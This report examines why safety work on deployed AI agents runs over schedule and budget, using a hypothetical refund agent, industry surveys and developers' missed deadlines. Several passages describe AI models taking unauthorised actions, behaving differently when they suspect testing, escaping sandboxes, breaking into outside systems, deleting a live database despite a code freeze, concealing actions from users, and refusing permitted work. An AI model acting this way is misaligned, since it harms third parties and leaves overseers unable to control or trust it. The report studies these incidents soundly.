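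Test results also go out of date when the agent or its rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite parts of an agent's software to make it cheaper to run, and kept only versions that passed a full set of tests. One change was to store the answer to a permission check instead of checking every time. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without the stored answer changing. After that, 22 of the 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder still worked. The original program also still worked, because it checked permission on every request.

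Zhang and colleagues built this change to expose the weakness, so 22 out of 24 doesn't predict the rate for ordinary updates. But a company can easily change its permission rules without thinking of it as a change to the agent.

A new model can change the rate of harm by a large factor. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that Anthropic ran newer models in reconstructions of scenarios where an earlier one had misbehaved. Severely harmful actions fell from 82% of runs to between 31% and 33%. The old figure would have been a bad forecast for the new models, and the next change could be for the worse. If the refund company's supplier replaces the model four times a year, the company has to pay for the 30,000 trials again each time or accept weaker evidence.

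Test cases may also differ from what real customers send. In another part of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues updated the tests after the rule change, and all 48 selected programs then passed. However, 3 of the 48 were unsafe on sequences of events that the researchers had composed separately. Running the same tests more times would not have revealed this.

Attackers are a harder problem, because they don't choose their messages at random. Someone who finds a request that makes the agent fail can send it over and over. An agent that passed 30,000 trials can then fail most of the time against that person, and the test results wouldn't help predict when. Testers can hire people to attack the agent, but if those people fail, it shows only that they couldn't break in during the time they had.

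Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude had to assess whether its situation was real or a test before acting. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. If that holds for the refund agent, the test will make it look safer than it is, and running more trials will make the tester more confident in an estimate that is wrong.

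Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing is real may be more reckless in a test than it would be at work. Security Affairs describes a research model that at first mistook the internet for a simulation, then recognised a real company's name and treated the company as off limits. A tester therefore can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed margin. Realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they carry their own risk.

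### When tests cause harm

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions Claude had taken on real websites during the company's testing and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

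*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case that Anthropic described, but those cases are few and already known, so this is weak evidence that the tools would catch new ones. Without live access, the tests were also less realistic. Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs they came from, Rijo notes, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

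Most of these cases were found during a search for more serious ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. If each incident was in a single transcript, someone who read 30,000 transcripts at random would have had about an even chance of missing all three.

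In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set that the full scan had missed. They then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the four. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and required the teams it reassigned to meet security criteria before returning to their old work.

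A budget based on the number of trials times the price of each would have covered none of this. Outside testers had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during its cybersecurity tests, and in 9 of 43 runs Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project, Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports.

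These rates don't apply to a refund agent, because the testers had asked the models to attack computer systems and had turned off the safeguards in released versions. Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. But the refund company could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, for example by connecting a test agent to the live payment system, so it should budget for isolating its tests and checking that the isolation works.

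### Safeguards in layers and release in stages

Engineers reasonably reply to these calculations that nobody relies on testing alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to the confidence they already have.

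The difference can be large. Suppose the refund company keeps card numbers in a separate system, and its engineers are 90% sure that the separation works and makes leaks practically impossible. If it doesn't work, they expect one leak in 1,000 tasks. (These figures are invented.) About 2,400 trials without a leak would then reduce their doubt from 10% to 1%. But if a faulty separation would leak only once in 5,000 tasks, they would need about 12,000. Both results also depend on the 90%, which is the engineers' opinion of their own work and may be too high, just as the students were too confident of finishing their schoolwork on time.

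Layers of defence can save even more testing, but only if they fail independently. If the agent tries to leak card details in fewer than one task in 100, and a filter independently misses fewer than one attempt in 100, details should leak in fewer than one task in 10,000. By the rule of three, each layer takes only 300 clean trials to test. But a filter built on the same model as the agent may be fooled by the same message. If it misses half of the agent's attempts, the combined rate could be as high as one in 200.

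Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for flight software, where engineers run several separately written versions of a program and choose the output by vote. They concluded that no experiment could establish independence at the reliability that aircraft need. The refund company can check independence at its target failure rate of one in 10,000, but only by testing the agent and the filter together, which takes the 30,000 trials it was trying to avoid. Testing the filter on real attempts would also be hard, because an agent that makes one attempt in 100 tasks would need 30,000 tasks to produce 300. Testers write artificial attempts instead, which may be easier to catch.

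A limit outside the model, such as the payment system's cap on refunds, is more dependable, and engineers can verify it by ordinary means. The cap keeps the cost of each undeserved refund low, though it doesn't make them rarer. The company can therefore tolerate more of them and needs fewer trials, but no such cap exists for a leaked card number.

Staged release moves part of the testing to real customers. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies before widespread use, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first. The refund company could launch after 3,000 clean trials and have employees read every reply before it goes out. At 1,000 e-mails a day, it would have 30,000 real cases in a month, and the employees would stop most of the leaks. At three minutes per reply, the reading would cost $60,000, the same as checking 30,000 test results. The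 company would launch sooner, but its six-month estimate ends at launch and so would leave out this work.

A pilot tests the agent on the people who happen to use it that month. Partners selected for the pilot may be more careful than the general public, and a rule change or a new model can make the results out of date before the pilot ends. Attackers also have little reason to target an agent that can't pay anyone without an employee's approval, so a pilot with few attacks is poor evidence about what they will try once the company removes that approval.

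## What do companies that deploy agents report about planned and actual costs?

Most companies that deploy AI agents report higher costs than they expected, and many report that security reviews delayed them by months. Hardly any report how much they had planned to spend. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026) cites the closest figure to an overrun ratio, a finding by the investor Menlo Ventures that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025.

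That figure covers all spending on AI, and safety work is only part of it. The refund company could spend 2.5 times its AI budget because its managers underestimated the cost of one agent, or because the agent worked so well that they bought more at the price they expected. According to Blake, business spending on AI has been growing several-fold a year, so extra purchases probably explain part of the overspending.

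### Costs above expectations

Vendors paid for most surveys on this subject, and they usually sell products meant to solve the problem they ask about. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running agents, has published two. For one, *The Hidden AI Tax* (2025), the research firm IDC surveyed 318 senior decision-makers at organisations with more than 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Of those deploying agents, 92% reported costs higher or much higher than expected.

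The 92% can't be compared directly with the record of ordinary IT, where about 41% of projects went over budget, because the 92% is a share of organisations, not projects. If each project has a 41% chance of going over budget, independently of the others, a company with five projects has a 93% chance of at least one overrun (1 − 0.59^5 ≈ 0.93). The survey result is therefore compatible with agents going over budget no more often than other software. This explanation doesn't work, though, if the respondents were thinking of their total costs.

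For DataRobot's *Unmet AI Needs* (2026), Dimensional Research surveyed 413 people directly responsible for developing agents, mainly in regulated industries such as banking and insurance. Of these, 72% reported higher operating costs than expected. DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026*, another page about the same survey, states that the 72% "exceeded their expected operating budgets". This is a stronger claim, because a company's costs can be higher than expected and still be within a budget that includes a reserve.

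When asked which costs had surprised them, half of the respondents named tokens (the pieces of text that model suppliers charge for), 43% named compliance audits, and 39% named the labour of maintaining and debugging the agent. The audit figure is the clearest sign that companies underestimate the cost of safety work, though the survey doesn't show by how much. Some of the token bill must also be for safety, because every test run uses tokens.

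In the same survey, 71% of respondents said running their agents cost more than building them, and 94% had operational failures after launch. Many of these failures would create more safety work. For example, 40% had seen an agent drift from its goal, and 24% had seen users get around its rules.

### Delays from security reviews

*The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) surveyed 152 IT and security leaders for Protegrity, a company that sells data protection. Of these, 82.9% agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed moving AI projects into production. That result alone is weak evidence, because people tend to agree with survey statements and a two-day delay on one project would count.

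Steffen then asked those who had agreed, 126 people, how long the delays were. The table converts their answers into numbers of people and counts the other 26 as having no delay, although 18 of them were neutral and may have had one.

| Delay | Respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None reported | 26 | 17% |
| Days | 6 | 21% |
| Weeks | 36 | 45% |
| 1–3 months | 47 | 76% |
| 4–6 months | 28 | 94% |
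| 7–12 months | 6 | 98% |
| More than 12 months | 3 | 100% |

The median delay is between one and three months, and the 80th percentile is between four and six months. Steffen didn't ask how long the work was supposed to take, so we can't calculate overrun ratios from these delays. On a six-month plan like the refund company's, the median delay would give a ratio of 1.2 to 1.5. The 80th percentile would give 1.7 to 2.0, a little below the ratio for the Windows security push.

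These numbers are rough. They cover AI projects of all kinds, and a respondent with ten projects may have described the worst one. Some respondents may also have counted a review as a delay even though it took as long as planned.

Other vendors' surveys suggest that safety work delays projects. Channel Dive reports that in a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 85% said gaps in traceability and explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects. A Dynatrace survey of 919 senior leaders found that half of agent projects were still at the pilot stage, partly because of trouble governing and validating agents, according to ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*. Jitterbit, which sells integration software, found that 39% of its respondents considered security and compliance the main obstacle, while under 15% named budget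 as a challenge. Companies may therefore notice underestimated safety work mostly as lost time, even when it also costs money.

Companies can also keep to the schedule by launching a weaker agent. Steffen asked whether companies had deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns, for example with fewer permissions than planned. Of the respondents, 42.8% said this happened frequently on high-value projects, and another 38.8% said it happened occasionally. The wording of the answers probably raised these shares, because anyone who wanted to answer "rarely" also had to agree that their security review was "highly streamlined".

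Steffen describes these restrictions as a loss, because companies pay for a full agent and get only some of its functions. Limiting permissions is also a normal part of safety work, and some of those agents should never have had the access their designers wanted. But if the business case assumed a fully autonomous agent, the company still got less than it planned for, and its cost and schedule figures don't show that shortfall. The same thing happened to Denmark's railway when its signalling programme delivered less than planned.

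### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement where the 40% comes from, though people often quote the prediction as a finding. The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but Gartner asked them how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any projects.

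Gartner still used the forecast more than a year later. In August 2026, one of its analysts in Japan gave a talk on choosing and using agents. DIGITAL X's *40% of agentic AI projects to be cancelled by the end of 2027* (2026, in Japanese) presents the talk as advice on avoiding cancellation. Nobody can check the forecast before the end of 2027, and it will be hard to check even then because the result will depend on which projects count as agentic. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones.

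A cancellation rate of 40% would also be fairly ordinary. S&P Global found that organisations scrapped an average of 46% of their AI projects between the proof of concept and broad adoption. Many of those cancellations had little to do with safety. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) describes a report which found that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. So even if Gartner turns out to be right, we couldn't conclude that safety work on agents is unusually expensive.

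A newer forecast is more relevant to safety. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps found only after an incident. The first forecast also gave a figure of 40%, but as a share of projects rather than enterprises. A bank that withdrew one agent and kept fifty would still count toward the newer figure.

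Companies may already have passed that level. The communications company Sinch surveyed more than 2,500 senior decision-makers at large enterprises in ten countries. About three-quarters said their companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, according to Customer Experience Dive. Nearly a third said the leading cause was exposure of customer data, and 16% said they couldn't work out what had gone wrong. Again, the share of agents withdrawn could be much lower than the share of companies that withdrew one. If each agent had about a one-in-four chance of being withdrawn, about three-quarters of companies with five agents would have withdrawn at least one.

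Among companies with mature governance, the share that had rolled back an AI customer agent rose to 81%. BriefGlance's *74% of Enterprises Roll Back AI Customer Agents Due to Governance Failures* says this challenges the idea that better governance is enough. But a company that monitors its agents closely will find more faults, and some companies probably improved their governance because they had just withdrawn an agent. The survey can't separate these explanations.

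### Why a working demonstration misleads

A demonstration of a refund agent, like one of a driverless car, only has to handle ordinary cases, while most of the safety work concerns rare ones. Managers who watch the demonstration succeed can easily conclude that the agent is almost finished.

*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents, starts from the view that building an agent is easier than knowing whether it works. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence on this in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. Technology companies including Google, Amazon and IBM supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

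Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct results. They relied on user feedback, expert review and comparisons between versions. Two of the teams, one working on insurance approvals for clinicians and the other on software incidents, needed months to collect and label test data. A mistake by the insurance agent might also go unnoticed until a patient's approval was late or somebody lost money. A demonstration shows none of this work, and a manager who has never built a test set could easily leave it out of the plan.

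Coding agents may widen the gap. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found that autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. If a manager sees changes arriving 2.8 times as fast and shortens the schedule to match, but releases come only 1.3 times as fast, the project will take about 2.2 times as long as planned (2.8 / 1.3). This overrun is hypothetical, and the estimate is too high if each release now contains more.

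The people doing the work can misjudge how long it will take, too. Bhati also cites an early 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, in which 16 experienced developers expected AI to speed them up but were 19% slower with it. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is one of the few that compared expected and measured results.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but this was only an instruction not to change anything, and the model could ignore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Software teams had taken this basic precaution for decades, but Replit announced it only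 after the deletion. The agent had been able to build an application without that separation, so nothing in the visible progress showed that it was missing.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, some of which helped to pay for the research. One company in a safety-regulated field had built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged how severe each would be and produced a table of requirements. The system worked as an experiment. To use it for safety, the company needed documented limits on its behaviour, but it couldn't produce them because the system may give different answers to the same question. A larger budget might not have helped, because nobody at the company knew how to do the remaining work.

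Neither case includes a planned or actual cost. The two cases show that safety work can appear late, but not how often this happens or how much it adds to the total cost.

### Agents that reach production because they do little

If rare situations cause most of the remaining work, a company should be able to launch sooner by keeping the agent out of them. The agents in production fit this prediction. Pan and colleagues found that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent diagnoses software faults but can only write reports for engineers, so it can't make a fault worse. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* also describes most deployments as narrow.

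Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found the same contrast within one company. The company deployed agents for the limited task of reviewing code, and they reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. It did not deploy to production any agents that would manage a whole process.

This supports the explanation only moderately, because neither study measured whether narrow agents took less time or money to launch, and companies may choose narrow agents for tasks that were easy anyway. The interviews do show that limits can make an agent acceptable when testing alone can't.

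Limiting what an agent does can also postpone costs until after launch. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 23 of the 31 teams that answered the question relied on people to check the agent's work. One safety-regulated company in the other study required two people to evaluate each code review. If the refund company launches early with an agent that only drafts replies, checking the drafts at the previous section's invented rate of $60,000 a month will cost another $1 million within 17 months, which an estimate that stops at launch would leave out.

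The checks may also get worse. According to Blake, the consultancy Thoughtworks warned in November 2026 of "human in the loop theater", in which approval becomes a formality. If a company pays for three minutes of checking per reply but gets ten seconds of attention, its budget looks accurate even though it is doing less safety work than it planned.

### Projects and costs missing from the record

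Pan and colleagues chose to study successful deployments, so their sample leaves out teams that gave up. Steffen's respondents could report how long a review had delayed a project, but not how long a cancelled project would have needed. According to S&P Global, nearly half of AI projects are scrapped before broad adoption, so including them could change the results a great deal. Some were probably cancelled because the safety work looked too expensive, and those would have had some of the highest overrun ratios.

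Companies also record safety work under other names. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners to rank their greatest challenges, 11 of 29 put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Five chose compliance and one chose governance. In Steffen's survey, more than half of respondents named security reviews as a main obstacle. The results differ partly because Steffen asked IT and security leaders, while Pan and colleagues asked the people building agents. An engineer who spends a month stopping an agent from sending refunds to the wrong customers would probably call that reliability work, although it is also safety work.

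BriefGlance reports that 84% of AI engineering teams in the Sinch survey spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure, which suggests that the hidden share could be large. If the refund company's team spent half its time that way, safety work would cost as much as the rest of the build, or $4 million instead of $1 million. But Sinch has an interest in the result, and "safety infrastructure" could include logging and access controls that any software needs. The figure is too vague to put in a budget, but it is a reason to doubt that 20% of the total is enough.

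Many companies also don't know what they spent. About 11% of organisations in a Gartner survey did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025, and in the IDC survey 71% had little or no control over where their AI costs came from. Estimates are probably even harder to find. When a survey asks whether costs were higher than expected, people have to remember what they expected, perhaps a year earlier, after they have seen the bill. The refund company at least has a written figure of $1 million for safety. If its managers had approved one budget of $5 million for everything and spent $8 million, they might have blamed the extra $3 million on token prices or slow developers.

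## Have AI developers and standards bodies met their own safety schedules?

Companies that deploy agents rarely publish their plans, but AI developers and public bodies sometimes announce dates for safety work, and anyone can check whether the work was done on time. These organisations have missed most of the better-known dates. In several cases the work took longer than expected, usually by weeks or months. In others the organisation changed its priorities or raised its own standard, so the missed date is poor evidence of how well it estimates. Hardly any of the announcements included a planned cost.

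### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on superintelligence alignment, which means ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a quarter of the way through the four years. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

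The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not missed it. But in November 2026 it still considered alignment alone too unreliable to prevent harm during training, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's promise of computing power was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered 20% of what the company had in 2023 and set no timetable for providing that share within the four years. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four.

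This case cannot show whether four years was a bad estimate, because OpenAI ended the originally planned project long before the four years were up. The project resembles the public-sector IT projects that lost most of their budgets, and a manager could learn from it that money promised for safety may never arrive.

### Products that waited for safety work

Delayed products provide better evidence, because the companies kept working on them until they could launch.

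In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen. It was due on new laptops on 18 June. Security researchers quickly found that Recall kept its records in an unencrypted database that malicious software could read. Microsoft added encryption, made the feature optional and withdrew it from the June launch. Recall became generally available on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

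Microsoft more likely left necessary work out of its plan than raised its standard after the criticism, because encrypting a record of everything on a person's screen is a basic precaution. The next date it set is clearer evidence of a missed schedule, because Microsoft already knew about the flaws by then. In August 2024, it promised testers a new version in October. They got it on 22 November, so the wait was about 1.3 times as long as promised.

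OpenAI has delayed two launches for shorter periods. It planned to give a small group of subscribers a new voice mode for ChatGPT in late June 2024, but postponed this by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content. The voice mode launched on 30 July. In July 2025, about a week before OpenAI was due to release a model whose weights anyone could download, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests because a company can't recall weights once they are public. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, roughly three weeks late.

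The new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is closer to an agent because it is meant to take actions inside other apps. Apple presented it in June 2024 and said its features would arrive over the following year. In March 2025, Apple admitted they would take "longer than we thought" and pushed them back to 2026. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later explained that the first version worked, but not reliably enough.

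Federighi was talking about quality rather than safety, so only part of this delay counts as a safety delay. But an assistant that sends a private message to the wrong person is both unreliable and unsafe, and nobody outside Apple can tell how much of the delay was due to each problem. Engineers who build agents also often record safety work as reliability work.

Developers also meet some of their dates. OpenAI said all paying subscribers would get the voice mode in autumn 2024, and it began the rollout on 24 September. On 2 September 2025 it promised parental controls for ChatGPT within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. OpenAI made both promises late in the work, when it presumably had a good idea of what was left to do.

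### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models that it had tried to cut off from the internet. The models got around the restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted research-cluster work that could run code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before restarting it.

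OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold without giving a restart date. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figure for either. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, but published no earlier estimate for comparison.

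OpenAI reported the two weeks only after they were over, so they don't show how long it had planned to take. But the work evidently wasn't finished by then. On 20 September an agent training on a search task found a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added two more independent barriers.

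The September breach is also a small test of a target OpenAI set in August. OpenAI wanted alerts sent within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. If an alert was serious, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, the system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit for staff applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as they should have.

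OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That shortens the last step, but deciding whether to give the order probably took most of the time in September.

The security work continued after that. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A team that had budgeted for one round of hardening in August would have needed at least two more by then. The refund company faces the same difficulty with rounds of testing, although a refund agent is far easier to contain than a model that can find unknown security flaws.

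Meanwhile, OpenAI was releasing models quickly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved that model on 28 September, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA.

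The launch had been only days or weeks away. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the company held the model back because it was worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

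OpenAI made its safety requirements stricter over the summer, and in August it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after the July break-in. But stricter requirements don't explain why the new model did worse than the old one. OpenAI had apparently planned on the model passing its tests and left no time in its schedule for a failure.

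This makes GPT-6.1 Astra fairly good evidence of underestimated safety work, but we can't calculate an overrun ratio for it because OpenAI never finished that work, choosing instead to focus on making later models safer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) notes, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for an improved Astra. A developer with another model nearly ready loses little by dropping a bad one. The refund company has only one agent, so it would have to repair that agent or give up.

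OpenAI shelved one model between September and November of that year but launched at least four others, so one cancellation is too little to generalise from. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those launches were on time.

### Promises in safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by the end of 2025, including some that had joined the agreement later. Several of the original 16 still had none.

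Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework on the day the Paris summit opened and promised an updated version within three months. It published that version on 20 August 2025, after a little over six months, which gives an overrun ratio of about 2.1. The company didn't explain the delay. Such frameworks are only a few pages long, so the writing can't have taken six months, and xAI may have been busy with other things.

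The frameworks rarely set dates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the companies tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards even during development.

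A developer can't be late on a promise in this form, because it has to wait until the safeguards are ready. The model's development is delayed instead. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, much of the work on Astra was still on hold because the systems it ran on didn't meet the stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra that month.

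OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its promise, at least from August onwards, and to have accepted some delay as a result. The framework gave managers no way to predict how long the delay would be. A company that wants to plan around such a rule needs its own forecast of when a model will cross the threshold and how much work the safeguards will take.

Some commitments are too vague to check against a schedule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing certain frontier training runs. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but gives no date for them, so OpenAI won't have missed a deadline if it still has none in 2028.

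By contrast, it promised on 18 August to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face incident "in the coming weeks", and did so on 26 August.

### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act describes the duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the duties the standard covers.

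In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver these standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, work planned for 23 months would take 40 to 43 months, an overrun ratio of 1.7 to 1.9.

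The Commission made its request while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law, so the committees started writing before they knew exactly what they had to cover. That explains part of the delay. But when the Commission chose the date, it knew that the law was unfinished and that European standards depend on agreement among experts from many countries and companies, which is usually slow. It still set a schedule that would hold only if little went wrong.

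The late standards then delayed the law. The EU has postponed the duties for systems such as recruitment software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the change mainly because companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards. Since these postponements resulted from the late standards, they are not separate evidence of underestimation.

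Other parts of the Act started on time. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect on 2 February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. A start date is easy to meet, however, because the rules take effect whether or not anyone is ready. The code of practice that explains the developers' duties was due on 2 May 2025 and was published on 10 July, ten weeks late but before the duties began.

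The AI Act is also one of the few cases with an official cost estimate. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected compliance for a typical €170,000 high-risk system to cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and checking it to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's price, far less than the 25% the refund company has budgeted for safety.

Later in 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. That is at least 28 times the official figure, but the two figures cover different costs. Most of the higher figure is the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. The Commission's supporting study estimated that setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company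 that already has such a system pays much less, and one that sells ten AI products can spread the cost over all of them.

The gap between the two figures isn't an overrun. Nobody can measure the actual cost until companies have complied with the high-risk duties for a while, which will be 2028 at the earliest. Judging by the regulatory record, the industry's total cost could be lower than the official estimate, but a small company without a quality management system could easily pay several times the figure for a typical product.

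### Which missed dates count as evidence

| Who promised what | Promised for | What happened | Main reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | team disbanded in May 2024 | priorities changed |
| Microsoft: Recall on new laptops | 18 June 2024 | 25 April 2025 | work underestimated |
| OpenAI: voice mode for first users | late June 2024 | 30 July 2024 | work underestimated |
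| OpenAI: voice mode for all subscribers | autumn 2024 | from 24 September 2024 | met |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon: safety frameworks | February 2025 | February 2025 | met |
| CEN and CENELEC: AI Act standards | 30 April 2025 | moved to late 2026 | work underestimated, law unfinished |
| European Commission: code of practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | unclear |
| xAI: updated framework | May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | unknown |
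| Apple: new Siri | within about a year of June 2024 | moved to 2026 | work underestimated, mostly on reliability |
| OpenAI: downloadable model | mid-July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | work underestimated |
| OpenAI: parental controls | early October 2025 | 29 September 2025 | met |
| OpenAI: report on the July incident | "coming weeks" after 18 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | met |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | shelved | work underestimated, standard possibly raised |

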